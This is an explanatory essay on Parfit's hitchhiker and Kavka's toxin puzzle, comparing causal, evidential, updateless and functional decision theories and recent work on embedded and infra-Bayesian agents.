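Charness and Dufwenberg explain this by guilt. In their model, the second player feels guiltier the more they believe they are letting the first player down. Let τ (tau) be the second player's estimate of how confident the first player is that they will roll, and let γ (gamma) be the second player's sensitivity to guilt. A roll gives the first player $10 on average, so the second player's guilt from keeping the $14 is equivalent to losing $10γτ. They will roll if 14 − 10γτ is less than 10, that is, if γτ exceeds 0.4. Someone whose γ is 0.5 would cheat a partner they thought was 70% confident in them, but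 not one they thought was 90% confident. A promise can therefore give the second player a reason to keep it, because it raises the first player's confidence and so increases the guilt of letting them down.

Other researchers have tested this explanation. *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* describes a double-blind rerun, meant to rule out that people kept their promises to impress an onlooker. The results were statistically indistinguishable from the originals. In *Why do people keep their promises*, Vanberg (2008) found that changes in the other person's expectations could not explain the effect of promises, and concluded that people prefer to keep promises for their own sake.

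On either account, the experiments do not show people overcoming the selfish traveller's problem. A person who would feel more than $1,000 worth of guilt at cheating the driver has different payoffs, and should pay according to CDT. The temptation in the laboratory was also only $4, so the results do not show how many people would pay $1,000.

### The driver's calculation

So far the driver has acted on every judgement, but a profit-seeking driver would first ask whether the judgement is worth acting on. The *h* and *f* in the general condition are chances of rescue, so the driver's opinion of the traveller affects them only if it changes whether the driver stops.

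Suppose that half of all stranded travellers would pay, that the fare is $1,000 and that the trip costs the driver $100. A driver with the average skill that Bond and DePaulo found can tell very little from a traveller's face. Travellers who seem honest will pay about 54% of the time, and those who seem dishonest about 45% of the time. The expected fare is therefore about $535 from the first group and $453 from the second. Both are well above $100, so the driver should pick up everyone. Refusers then do better than payers, because they get the same lift for free. The driver's judgement of honesty would affect whom to pick up only if the trip cost between about $453 and $535.

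The 99% driver, by contrast, can expect $990 from each traveller who seems honest and $10 from each who seems dishonest, so if the trip costs $100, it makes sense to take the first group and leave the second. But if only one traveller in a thousand would pay, most of those who seemed honest would be liars the driver had misjudged. Only about 9% of them would pay, so the driver could expect about $90 from each and should not stop for anyone. An honest traveller could then be left to die because too few others would pay.

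Knowing a person's motives can be more useful for detecting lies than watching their behaviour. In *Overlooking the Obvious*, Bond, Howard and colleagues (2013) told judges what incentives speakers had to lie, and the judges separated lies from truths almost perfectly. They could do so because the incentives differed between speakers and predicted who would lie. In the desert, knowing the incentives would not help the driver pick out the payers, because every traveller has the same incentive to keep the $1,000. A driver who went by incentives alone would be the driver in the game tree, who assumes that nobody will pay.

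### Binding oneself and changing one's values

A traveller who follows CDT does not want to be a refuser. As in Newcomb's problem, CDT recommends being bound before the prediction is made. With the 99% driver, being bound to pay would raise the traveller's expected value from −$990,000 to −$10,990. They should be willing to pay almost any sum below the difference, $979,010, for a way to bind themselves.

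In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Wolfgang Schwarz is sympathetic to the idea that an ideally rational agent would have this ability. But he thinks agents who have bound themselves make no decision when the time comes and just carry out the plan blindly. A bound traveller would hand over the money without rationally deciding to pay. If Schwarz is right, one can be glad that the traveller gets home and still hold that CDT gives the correct answer to anyone who has a choice in town.

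A less mechanical solution is for the traveller to change what they care about. If they came to value keeping their word at more than $1,000, paying would have the best causal effects by their new values, so they would pay while still following CDT. Unlike the traveller in Parfit's hypnosis case, they would not need a new belief about what is rational.

It matters which value the traveller acquires. On reaching town, a person who only dreads feeling guilty would gladly buy a $5 pill that removed guilt and keep the rest of the money. A person who cares about keeping the promise itself would refuse the pill, because taking it would lead them to break the promise. Vanberg's result therefore describes a sturdier kind of honesty than Charness and Dufwenberg's. But the new value would outlast the journey and apply to other promises, including some that the traveller would have been better off breaking.

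### What a CDT agent would rewrite itself to be

An AI system that can edit its own code could go further and replace the way it makes decisions. In his 2009 post, Yudkowsky assumed that a self-modifying agent that expected to meet such problems would soon do this. If so, CDT's failure in the desert might seem unimportant, since an agent that started with CDT would repair itself.

Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, show that the repair would be incomplete. They imagine an agent that will play a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Each copy gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Before the copying, the agent can cause both copies to cooperate by rewriting itself to cooperate, so CDT recommends doing so. After the copying, each agent believes it cannot influence the other's choice.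 Rewriting itself to cooperate then seems only to lower its own payoff, so both defect and get 1. The agent's preferences haven't changed, but it can no longer cause both copies to cooperate.

More generally, CDT recommends that an agent rewrite itself so that it later makes whatever choices would have been best, judged by what it could cause at the time of the rewrite. Arbital's *Son of CDT* describes this successor as treating the moment of its creation as one "of magical significance". The successor takes account of predictions that depend causally on the rewrite, but ignores the influence of its choices on any other predictions.

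Imagine two drivers. The first reads the traveller's face after the traveller has had a chance to change their own decision rule. The second studied a complete scan of the traveller's brain a week ago and worked out what the traveller would do in town, including any change to the rule on the way. Becoming someone who pays causes the first driver to rescue the traveller, but nothing the traveller does today can change last week's scan. By CDT's standards, a rule of paying the second driver would not raise the chance of rescue and would cost $1,000 if the rescue happened. The traveller therefore adds an exception to the rule for drivers who rely on old scans, and the second driver, who predicted the exception, does not stop.

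Soares and Fallenstein show how expensive this could be with a case they call retro blackmail. A researcher has the original code of a wealthy AI system and can release a virus that would cost each of them $150 million unless the system pays $100 million to stop it. The researcher will release it only if confident that the system will pay. The system knows all this and has time to rewrite itself before the researcher decides. It would do well to rewrite itself to refuse, because the researcher would have foreseen this from the original code and not released the virus. But CDT treats the researcher's forecast as already fixed. If the virus arrives, paying will be $50 million cheaper than refusing, so the system leaves itself open to blackmail. If it were sure that the researcher expected it to stay that way, it would even spend $49 million to stop someone else from making it refuse.

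An earlier warning would not help, because the researcher reasons about a copy run from the *original* code, and from its first moment the system treats that copy's choice as independent of its own.

### Is it inconsistent to want to be bound?

Yudkowsky and Soares think that a correct theory of rational choice should imply that agents ought to use it. Under CDT, an agent should stop using CDT for future problems but keep using it for those already under way, which they consider a serious defect. They also point out that precommitment takes foresight and can use up resources, whereas an agent that acted as it would have wanted to commit itself to act would need neither.

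They report that two defenders of CDT, Simon Burgess and James Joyce, accept the conclusion and hold that it is rational to be inconsistent over time in this way. Burgess (2012), in *Newcomb's problem and its conditional evidence*, argues that one can have a reason to *intend* to do something without having a reason to do it. The traveller in the desert has a reason to intend to pay, because the intention would show and bring about the rescue. Once in town, the traveller no longer needs the intention and never had a separate reason to pay.

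The traveller's change of mind also involves no contradiction, since, as in Parfit's account, one verdict is about acquiring a disposition and the other is about an act. In *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, Schwarz defends CDT on the ground that agents control only their present choice and have to treat their own later choices much as they would another person's. On this view, the traveller in the desert is like someone who needs a loan guaranteed by an unreliable relative. They may wish the relative were different, but that wish is no reason for the relative to pay.

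Switching to EDT would not restore consistency. Soares and Fallenstein find EDT similarly unstable, and Arntzenius argues in *No Regrets* (2007) that EDT, unlike CDT, violates the principle that a rational person should not be able to foresee regretting their decisions.

Schwarz also argues against becoming a one-boxer before knowing what problems one will face. In his case Newcomb's Revenge, a demon puts the million in the opaque box only for people who would take *two* boxes in the original problem. Everyone takes both boxes from the demon, so committed one-boxers leave with $1,000 and committed two-boxers with $1,001,000. Whether a disposition makes an agent richer therefore depends on which predictors the agent is likely to meet. This is a fair point about Newcomb's problem, where both predictors are equally strange. It has less force for the hitchhiker, because drivers who want their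 fare are far more common than drivers who reward people for cheating other drivers.

The defence works best when the agent can bind itself before anyone makes a prediction, since CDT then recommends doing so. In retro blackmail the agent never has that chance, because the prediction is based on its original code. Only the programmer could have acted early enough. A programmer who followed CDT and expected the system to meet blackmailers of this kind would have a good causal reason to give it a different decision theory.

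## The same driver under updateless and functional decision theory

A programmer who expects a system to meet good predictors needs to give it a decision rule that will still make it pay the driver once it is in town. Wei Dai, a contributor to LessWrong, proposed one in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), a short post whose central idea became known as updateless decision theory (UDT). Yudkowsky was working on a related theory at the time, and he and Soares later published functional decision theory (FDT). An agent that follows either UDT or FDT pays the driver without needing a contract or a change of values.

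### The world as a program

Dai asks the reader to imagine being an AI's decision procedure. The procedure has access to its own source code, S, and to a string of data, X, that holds all its memories and observations. It has to return an output, Y. It evaluates each possible Y by what would follow if S returned Y when given X, rather than by what a physical act would cause.

Some of the consequences are computational. Any program that runs S on X as one of its steps would receive Y and continue from there. Other consequences are logical. If a program contains different code that always gives the same answers as S, that code would also return Y, even though neither runs the other. Dai then treats the physical universe as a program that contains S. An agent unsure which universe it lives in considers many such programs and gives each a weight.

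The hitchhiker's world fits into a few lines, in the style of the program Dai wrote for counterfactual mugging, a case about paying after losing a coin toss:

```
def P(reading):
    balance = 0
    forecast = driver_model("in town")
    if reading == "mistaken":
        forecast = opposite(forecast)
    if forecast == "pay":
        if S("in town") == "pay":
            balance -= 1000
    else:
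        balance -= 1000000
    return balance
```

S is the traveller's decision procedure, and `driver_model` is the driver's model of it, which gives the same answers. The traveller's answer to the input "in town" therefore affects both whether the driver stops and what the traveller does in town, if they get there. The driver's reading of the traveller is correct with weight 0.99 and mistaken with weight 0.01.

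| S("in town") returns | Driver reads correctly | Driver is mistaken | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| "pay" | rescued and pays: −$1,000 | left behind: −$1,000,000 | −$10,990 |
| "refuse" | left behind: −$1,000,000 | rescued and keeps the money: $0 | −$990,000 |

The traveller returns "pay". The same averages favoured paying when we compared policies from the desert, but Dai's traveller calculates them after arriving in town and seeing the street signs.

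A traveller who follows EDT would first exclude every run that ends in the desert. Dai's traveller instead uses the input "in town" to identify which of the procedure's answers it is choosing. The driver's forecast depends on that answer in every run, including those in which the traveller never arrives, so the $1,000,000 loss stays in the sum. The agent may ignore only those programs that neither run S on this input nor depend on the answer in any other way.

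The agent still responds to evidence. In another of Dai's examples, an agent draws balls from an urn with five red and five white, and before each draw it states a probability that the next ball is red, which is scored by a logarithmic rule. If the first ball is red, the agent's answer to the input "one red so far" affects its score only in the orders that begin with red. The second ball is also red in four ninths of those orders, so the best answer is 4/9, the same as for an agent that updates in the usual way. Nobody in this example predicts the agent, so its answer makes no difference in the orders it has ruled out. In the desert, the two methods disagree because the driver predicts what the agent will do.

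### From single outputs to whole policies

McAllister, in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, gives exact definitions of Dai's original theory, now called UDT1, and of an improved version, UDT1.1. Let E be a complete history of every program the agent cares about, and U(E) the value the agent places on it. The agent also has what Dai called a mathematical intuition, a function M. For each input X and output Y, M gives the probability that E would be the history if the agent returned Y on X. These probabilities add up to 1. On receiving X, a UDT1 agent computes

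EU_X(Y) = Σ M(X, Y, E) × U(E)

for every possible output, summing over all histories, and returns the output with the highest total.

This is enough for the hitchhiker, who makes a choice on only one input. Dai later found a simple game in which it is not enough. Someone copies an agent and shows one copy the number 1 and the other the number 2. Each copy must choose A or B without communicating. They get $10 each if they choose differently and nothing if they choose the same.

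The copy that sees 1 has to work out what would happen if S returned A on input 1, which depends on what S returns on input 2. If the agent thinks A and B are equally likely on input 2, both of its own options are worth $5. The other copy faces the same tie, and because the two run the same code, they break it the same way and get nothing. If the agent instead expects its copy to match whatever it does, both options look worthless. We could give the agent an M that already expects B on input 2, but then we would be supplying the solution ourselves.

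A UDT1.1 agent chooses a complete mapping from inputs to outputs, which is what we have been calling a policy. M now gives the probability of each history if the agent were to implement the mapping f. The agent computes

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E)

for every mapping it might implement, finds the mapping f\* with the highest total, and on receiving X returns f\*(X). It can do all the work before it looks at X. In the copying game there are four mappings. Choosing A on both inputs or B on both earns nothing, and each of the other two earns $10. Both copies search the same list and break the tie the same way, so they settle on the same mapping, perhaps "A on 1, B on 2". Each then looks up its own number and they win. One comment beneath Dai's post describes a similar procedure: the agent returns what its creator would have written in a giant lookup table, given enough time to work out the best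 output for every input.

Neither formula alone shows that the traveller should pay, because the recommendation depends on M. If M gave both policies the same chance of rescue, a UDT1.1 agent would refuse to pay. The case for paying needs a reason to think that the driver's forecast varies with the traveller's policy, even though the forecast comes first.

### What depends on a decision

Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory (TDT) was about this kind of dependence. *Timeless Decision Theory*, his 2010 paper, adds nodes to causal diagrams. Each new node represents the output of a computation, and everything that runs or models the computation depends on that node. TDT represents the agent's decision as one of these nodes, so when the agent considers deciding differently, an accurate prediction of the decision changes too.

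Correlation alone does not create this dependence. Yudkowsky uses a variant of the smoking lesion problem in which a gene makes people more likely both to chew gum and to die of throat abscesses, while chewing gum gives some protection against the abscesses. A timeless agent chews the gum because, although its decision is evidence about its genes, the gene does not contain a model of the decision. A driver who works out what the traveller will do in town does have such a model.

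Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation subjunctive dependence. When two physical systems compute the same function, the behaviour of each subjunctively depends on that function. In their example, two working calculators on opposite sides of the world both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048, though neither causes the other's result. If both calculators are also pink, that is a coincidence, since buying a green one in Paris would not change the colour of the one in Tokyo. Ordinary causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. A clerk who copies down what the Paris calculator shows would have written something else if the sum had come out differently. When a predictor makes mistakes, the dependence is weaker but does not disappear.

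Their formula for FDT is easiest to understand next to the corresponding one for CDT:

CDT(P, G, x) = argmax_a E(V | do(ACT = a), OBS = x)

FDT(P, G, x) = argmax_a E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

P stands for the agent's probabilities, G for a graph of what depends on what, x for the agent's observation and V for the value of the outcome. "Argmax_a" selects the option *a* with the highest expected value. The "do" operation sets one variable directly and recalculates only the variables that depend on it in the graph.

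In the CDT formula, the agent sets its own physical act, whereas in the FDT formula it sets the output of its decision procedure, wherever anyone runs or models that procedure. The CDT agent also conditions on its observation. In the FDT formula, the observation appears only in the variable's name, so a traveller in town sets *the procedure's output for the input "in town"*. If that output is "pay", the driver probably stops and the traveller pays. If it is "refuse", the driver probably leaves, so the traveller usually never reaches town to refuse. The expected values are the same as in Dai's version.

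TDT changed which things count as depending on a decision. UDT added weights on possible worlds that the agent never revises in response to what it observes. This difference matters for the hitchhiker because a traveller who used Yudkowsky's diagrams but first conditioned on being in town would treat the rescue as settled and keep the money. FDT combines the two ideas. The formula above selects a single output, but Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version that selects a whole policy, as UDT1.1 does.

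A defender of CDT will object that refusing leaves the traveller $1,000 richer whatever the driver forecast. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that this comparison changes the act but not the decision procedure. They liken it to imagining that a working calculator shows 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum is still 7336. In their view, every way of imagining alternatives has its own version of the rule "never take an option that is worse whatever happens", so we cannot choose between theories by appealing to the rule. This is a fair reply, but it gives the defender of CDT no reason to imagine alternatives in the way FDT requires.

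### Updating and dependence

UDT and FDT differ from CDT in what they take to depend on the agent's decision and in whether the agent updates before evaluating its options. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) separates these two differences using diagrams with two layers. The lower layer contains particular events, such as a forecast or a payment, and the upper layer contains the mechanisms behind them. The mechanism behind an act is the agent's decision rule, which specifies what the agent does for each observation.

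In the hitchhiker's diagram, one arrow runs from the traveller's rule to the driver's forecast and another from the rule to the act in town. The forecast determines whether the driver rescues the traveller. A traveller who follows CDT sets the act directly, which cuts the arrow from rule to act and so disconnects the act from the forecast. A traveller who follows EDT leaves that arrow intact, but conditioning on being in town blocks the path from act to forecast. A traveller who follows FDT sets the rule and conditions on nothing, so the choice affects the outcome through both the forecast and the payment.

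Three kinds of dependence, each with or without updating, give six decision theories. MacDermott and colleagues compare them on two problems. One is a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, which Yudkowsky and Soares had shown to have the same structure as the hitchhiker. The other is a prisoner's dilemma between two agents with identical source code. The middle column below applies the same definitions to a driver who has never seen the traveller but has studied an exact copy of the traveller.

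| Theory | Driver who reads the traveller | Driver who studied a copy | Prisoner's dilemma with a twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | refuses | refuses | cooperates |
| CDT | refuses | refuses | defects |
| FDT with updating | refuses | refuses | cooperates |
| EDT without updating | pays | pays | cooperates |
| CDT without updating | pays | refuses | defects |
| FDT | pays | pays | cooperates |

When the driver reads the traveller, whether the traveller pays depends only on whether they update on being in town. Even CDT pays if the agent chooses a rule without updating on that observation, because the rule is a physical cause of what the driver sees. But a traveller who compares rules given that they are in town will still find that the rule of refusing leaves them $1,000 better off.

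The kind of dependence a decision theory recognises matters when the driver has studied a copy of the traveller. The traveller and the copy have the same source code, but changing one's rule would not physically change the other's. An updateless follower of CDT therefore treats the forecast as independent of their rule and refuses to pay. A follower of FDT thinks of the two rules as one piece of mathematics, so both change together and the follower pays. An updateless follower of EDT also pays, because they take their own rule as evidence about the copy's.

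FDT's advantage here comes with what MacDermott and colleagues call an epistemic problem. One could learn what updateless EDT requires by watching many travellers and comparing how payers and refusers fare, including those whom drivers leave behind. One could learn what updateless CDT requires by assigning rules to travellers at random. But nobody has described an experiment that would reveal what depends on a piece of mathematics, which FDT requires us to know. MacDermott and colleagues therefore suggest that updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute for FDT.

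A traveller using updateless EDT could mistake coincidence for dependence only if they didn't know the relevant facts about themselves. If drivers stop only for people in suits, and people in suits happen to be more likely to pay, then payers will get more lifts, although not because they pay. But travellers can see what they are wearing, and if their calculation takes this into account from the start, they learn nothing more about the lift from being payers. In the smoking lesion problem the agent does lack such knowledge, but MacDermott and colleagues note that philosophers doubt whether that problem is well defined.

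UDT's place in the table is less clear. Dai meant it to be updateless and evidential, but MacDermott and colleagues think UDT's idea of dependence matches FDT's. The question is hard to settle because neither theory has a complete formal definition.

### Supposing that one's procedure gives a different answer

FDT requires the traveller to compare what would happen if their procedure returned "pay" with what would happen if it returned "refuse", but one of these is impossible. If the procedure returns "pay" on the input "in town", that is a mathematical fact, like the sum of 6288 and 1048, and there is no possible world in which the same procedure returns "refuse" on the same input.

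This is awkward because in standard logic anything follows from a contradiction. "If my procedure returned 'refuse', the driver would leave me behind" is true, but so is "If my procedure returned 'refuse', the driver would give me a million dollars". An agent that chose by looking for proofs of sentences like these might prove the second one and act on it.

Yudkowsky and Soares would have liked to define an operation that takes any mathematical sentence, true or false, and gives the probabilities that would hold if it were true, but they don't know how. Their formula instead assumes that the agent already has the graph G, which shows what would change along with the procedure's output. They say that how to construct such a graph is perhaps the largest open problem for FDT. Dai's mathematical intuition leaves the same problem unsolved in UDT.

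Yudkowsky and Soares regard the problem as technical rather than philosophical, since mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow from conjectures that may turn out to be false. The comparison is only partly helpful, because a mathematician usually doesn't know whether the conjecture is true, while the traveller may be almost certain of paying and still need to know what refusing would lead to. They say that a traveller in this position should imagine the driver's forecast changing too, rather than hold fixed the forecast the traveller now believes to be correct. Their theory needs this step, but the step doesn't provide a way to find out what else would change.

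Schwarz also complains that they never explain how to calculate probabilities under an impossible supposition. He questions why the supposition has to be a mathematical falsehood. The traveller could instead imagine being someone with a different decision rule, which is possible because some people do refuse to pay.

Yudkowsky and Soares reject a similar proposal because the predictor has modelled the agent's actual procedure, so an agent that imagines having a different one must also imagine the predictor's model changing to match, which brings back the original problem. This is a good objection when the driver has studied a copy of the traveller, but it is much weaker when the driver reads the traveller's face, because a traveller with a different rule would have looked different. For Parfit's original driver, then, one can explain why paying is the better policy without supposing anything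 impossible. The problem is serious when the agent and the predictor have no physical connection except a common origin, which is also when FDT and updateless CDT disagree.

### What "in town" means for a traveller who never arrives

If the driver never makes mistakes, no refuser ever gets to town. We saw that this leaves EDT with an undefined probability. It also makes it unclear what the driver is predicting, since the refuser never has the chance to refuse.

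The driver's accuracy has to be defined by what the traveller *would* do on arrival, not by what actually happens. Otherwise, a driver who predicted that nobody would pay, and so left everybody in the desert, would never be wrong, because people left in the desert pay nothing.

MacDermott and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from a different puzzle. With transparent boxes, an agent might decide to take one box if and only if the million is missing. A predictor who fills the box exactly when it expects the agent to take one box would always be wrong about this agent. They propose that an accurate prediction should depend on the agent's decision rule rather than its decision. A predictor can then correctly forecast what this agent would do on seeing a full box, and leave the box empty.

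The same proposal works for the hitchhiker. A rule has an entry for every input, including inputs that the agent will never receive. In the program above, `driver_model` looks up the entry for "in town" in every run, whether or not the traveller gets there. If the driver is perfect, the paying policy is worth −$1,000 and the refusing policy −$1,000,000. This calculation never divides by the probability of refusing in town, so it works even though that probability is zero. It assumes that the driver can finish working out the traveller's answer, but an agent with far more computing power than the driver might prevent that.

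If the driver predicts perfectly, a traveller who would refuse to pay never reaches town. For that traveller, "I am in town" is only a premise in the driver's reasoning and is never true. The driver would also leave behind anyone who would think on arrival, "The driver must have expected me to pay, so now I can safely keep the money," and act on it, because the driver would foresee that reasoning in the desert. This doesn't require creating a simulated traveller, just as we can work out what a calculator will show without using a second calculator.

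### Attempts to build such agents

Most of this work is still theoretical, but researchers have begun to implement parts of it. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) tested an infra-Bayesian agent on Newcomb's problem in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. Infra-Bayesianism is a framework for agents in a world too complicated for any of their hypotheses to be exactly right. When an agent has no good basis for assigning probabilities to its hypotheses, it chooses the policy with the best worst case across them.

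Their version of the problem had $1 in the transparent box and either $10 or nothing in the opaque one. The agent could randomise, taking one box with probability *p*. A predictor with accuracy α read the policy and forecast one box with probability *p*(2α − 1) + (1 − α). The agent's average reward is $10 times that probability, plus $1 times the probability that it takes both boxes, 1 − *p*. Raising *p* increases this average if 10(2α − 1) exceeds 1, that is, if α exceeds 0.55. The agent took one box above that accuracy and both boxes below it.

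This success is modest because the program already contained the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so the agent had nothing to learn. The box was also opaque, and an ordinary EDT agent takes one box in that case too. A test closer to Parfit's hitchhiker would show the agent the result of the prediction before it chose.

The framework's way of updating is relevant to that test. When an observation rules out some course of events, an ordinary Bayesian agent drops it from the calculation. An infra-Bayesian agent keeps the value of those events as a fixed amount and adds it to its later evaluations, so that its later choices fit its earlier plans. But the agent in the Newcomb test did no updating, so we can't tell from the experiment whether updating this way would lead it to pay a driver.

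Judging policies by their worst case can prevent catastrophes but also sacrifice reward, as Aryal and colleagues found in a gambling task where the more rewarding of two arms might be a trap. In one condition, 99% of worlds contained the trap, but a Bayesian agent initially assumed that only 1% did. Its catastrophe rate was 65%, against 4% for the infra-Bayesian agent. When only 1% of worlds were dangerous, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution left it a median of 39.6 units of reward short of the best policy, while a well-informed Bayesian agent fell 0.4 short. In the desert, if the hypotheses of a traveller who judges by the worst case included a driver who never stops for anyone, the worst case would be death under either policy, and the traveller would have no reason to prefer paying.

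*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues at Google, 2025) develops a mathematical theory of agents that predict their own actions as well as their surroundings. A standard learning agent models the world as separate from itself, whereas this kind of agent considers whole universes that contain it and is uncertain about its own behaviour. Its choices can therefore be evidence about what similar agents will do, and it cooperates with an exact copy in the prisoner's dilemma. It conditions on each action as an event that might or might not happen, so it doesn't need to suppose anything impossible.

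The theory also explains where the connection between agents comes from, which FDT leaves to whoever draws the graph. Let K be the length of the shortest program that produces something. The similarity between an agent's policy and its environment, which may contain other agents, is roughly

K(policy) + K(environment) − K(both together),

plus a constant. Two agents that reason alike are cheaper to describe together than separately. Meulemans and colleagues prove that an agent that starts out favouring simple universes always expects some connection of this kind, whichever programming language defines simplicity, and that for some pairs the connection is as strong as one likes.

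But these agents revise their beliefs as they observe and choose as EDT recommends, so they belong in the first row of the classification above. An embedded agent that reached town and expected no further dealings with the driver would take the rescue as given and keep the $1,000. The most powerful agents in the theory also rely on an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions no computer can, so nobody could run them as described. An embedded agent would pay the driver if it compared policies using its original beliefs, which would make it a version of the updateless EDT that MacDermott and colleagues recommend.

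## Kavka's toxin puzzle: can an agent resolve to act against its later interest?

When Dai proposed UDT in 2009, philosophers had already been arguing for a quarter of a century about agents who carry out a plan against their interest after receiving its reward. Much of the argument was about a case that seems to demand less of the agent than the hitchhiker case does, because the agent only has to form an intention.

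### A million dollars for an intention

In *The Toxin Puzzle*, Kavka (1983) imagines that an eccentric billionaire puts a vial of toxin in front of you. Drinking it would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay you $1 million tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink the toxin tomorrow afternoon. A brain scanner that you fully trust will check at midnight whether you have the intention. You need not drink the toxin to get the money, which will arrive hours beforehand, and you are then free to change your mind.

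The money is harder to earn than it looks. If you plan to collect the million and leave the toxin alone, you do not intend to drink it, and the scanner will show this. So perhaps you will have to drink it after all. But by 10 a.m. the money will either be in your account or not, and nothing you do in the afternoon can change that. You will have no reason to drink, and you know this now.

Kavka rules out the usual ways of making yourself intend to drink the toxin. In his story, your son, a Pentagon strategist, suggests that if you don't drink, a contract could give all your assets to your least favourite political party, or a hitman could have orders to kill you. Your daughter, a lawyer, finds that the billionaire's terms forbid such incentives, along with hypnotists and deliberate forgetting. Promising yourself that you will drink would help only if you took pride in never releasing yourself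 from such promises, and you don't.

Kavka concludes that we cannot intend things at will. If an intention were a command you gave yourself, you could win the million dollars just by giving the command at midnight. He thinks intentions are dispositions to act that are based on reasons for acting, so those reasons limit what we can intend, much as evidence limits what we can believe. He also concludes that you can have a reason to intend something without having a reason to do it, since the prize rewards you for intending to drink the toxin and not for drinking it.

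### Rewarding an intention and rewarding an act

| | Hitchhiker | Toxin puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| What earns the reward | A forecast that the traveller will pay | An intention, at midnight, to drink |
| Who reads the agent's mind | A driver who wants the fare | A brain scanner |
| What the later act costs | $1,000 | A day of illness |
| Who loses if the agent backs out | The driver | Nobody |

Greene considers the first difference crucial. Under CDT, an agent who can acquire the intention before midnight should do so, and should drop it once the scan is over. Both steps make the agent better off, so following CDT in the afternoon does not cost them the million. But suppose the billionaire instead pays people whom he *predicts* will drink. An agent who follows CDT will not drink, so the billionaire predicts this and does not pay. This case has the same structure as Parfit's hitchhiker.

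Binding yourself also works differently in the two versions. If the billionaire rewards a prediction that you will drink, making sure that you will drink secures the money. In Kavka's version it may not, as the philosopher Edward McClennen pointed out, because being certain to drink is not the same as intending to drink. A prisoner who knows that the guards will pour the toxin down their throat does not intend to drink it.

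A UDT agent's choice in Kavka's version depends on how intentions work. The most profitable policy would be to intend at midnight to drink the toxin and then refuse it in the afternoon. But if nobody can intend to do what they foresee they will not do, an agent that knows its own policy cannot follow that one. The best remaining policy is then to intend to drink the toxin and to drink it.

The last row of the table matters because some people may think the traveller should pay because they promised to and because the driver took the trouble to rescue them. The billionaire would have no such complaint if you didn't drink, since he said from the start that you need not. If there is a reason to drink the toxin, it has to come from your having adopted the plan.

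### Why the intention may be impossible

*So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?* reports wide agreement that ordinary rational people could not form the intention just by deciding to. Levy (2009), in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, sets out the argument. Whether you have won will not depend on what you do in the afternoon, so you will have no good reason to drink, and the pain will be a substantial reason not to. You know all this tonight. You cannot intend to do something when you believe you will have no good reason to do it and a substantial reason not to. You therefore cannot form the intention or win the money.

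A larger prize would not help you form the intention. A billion dollars would make you want the intention more, but it would give you no more reason to drink the toxin. Levy points out that anyone who argues that the intention must be possible because it would be rational to have it is assuming what Kavka disputes.

The most doubtful step is the claim that you cannot intend to do what you believe is irrational. People seem to intend things they think foolish, such as having a fifth drink. Levy mentions a safer version, that you cannot intend to do what you *know* you will not do, which is close to Parfit's remark about deciding. On this version, a reckless person who expected to drink the toxin could win the million. Kavka's conclusion would still hold for anyone who knew they would think clearly in the afternoon and act accordingly.

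One reply is that an agent can create its own reason to drink. The blog post *Resolutions and Rational Bootstrapping* (2009) suggests doing this with what the psychologist George Ainslie called private side bets. You might stake your confidence in your own resolutions on drinking the toxin. If you value that confidence more than a day's health, backing out becomes the worse option. This is a sensible way to live, but it solves the puzzle by adding a later benefit to drinking, and the agent in Kavka's story has none.

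Greene also gives a reason to doubt that such bets work. A runner who usually does four laps can get out of the house only by making a deal with himself to do three. He foresees that after the third lap a fourth will seem worthwhile, so he stops believing in the deal and stays home. He might keep to three laps today to seem reliable to himself tomorrow. But tomorrow he will know why he did it, and will still expect to do whatever seems best after the third lap.

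The other main reply is that you do have a reason to drink, because you earlier formed a rational intention to do so and everything has turned out as you then expected. If an intention can make the intended act rational in this way, you can expect to drink and so can intend to. Gauthier and McClennen are the best-known defenders of this reply.

### Gauthier's test

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), Gauthier defended constrained maximisation. A constrained maximiser keeps mutually beneficial agreements even when cheating would benefit them more, but only with people they expect to do the same. Gauthier argued that acts are rational when they come from a disposition worth having, a view Parfit rejected. On this view, the traveller should pay.

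Greene restates the proposal as the rule that an agent should carry out a plan if following it was best at some earlier time. But the rule does not specify which earlier time. In the desert, before the driver has decided, the best plan is to pay, but a minute after the driver has agreed to help, the best plan is to keep the money.

Gauthier offers a more exact test in *Assure and Threaten* (1994). He retells Hume's story with a farmer who will sell up after the harvest and retire to Florida, where no neighbour's opinion can hurt him. Like Parfit's traveller, this farmer cannot sincerely offer to return a favour if at each moment he does what is best from then on. Gauthier concludes that we should judge a way of deliberating by all its effects on how well a person's life goes, including the effects of both the acts it recommends and the acts it makes possible, such as giving a sincere assurance.

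Some assurances are still not worth honouring. Gauthier's test is whether honouring the assurance leaves you better off than if you had given none. Suppose you promise to meet someone come what may, having forgotten that you need the time to prepare for an important interview. You would have done better to promise nothing, so you should break the promise if missing the meeting would only be a minor inconvenience to the other person. But if you offer $100 for something that is worth that much to you, and then realise that the owner would have taken $50, you should still pay, because sellers would have no reason to deal with someone who backed out of every offer that later seemed excessive.

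The traveller passes this test because they would have been left in the desert if they had given no assurance. They should pay even if they offered $5,000 to a driver who would have accepted $1,000. But suppose they learn in town that a search party had been nearby and would have rescued them for free. Honouring the assurance would then leave them worse off than if they had never given it, so they should keep the money.

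By the same test, you should drink the toxin, because a million dollars and a day's illness is better than neither. Gauthier knows that many people find this crazy, but he thinks it "mad not to be the sort of person who would drink the toxin". He asks doubters to imagine being strapped to a couch overnight with a tube in their mouth and a time lock set to release the toxin in the morning. If this were the only way to convince the billionaire, it would be worth the discomfort, and deciding to drink would involve less discomfort.

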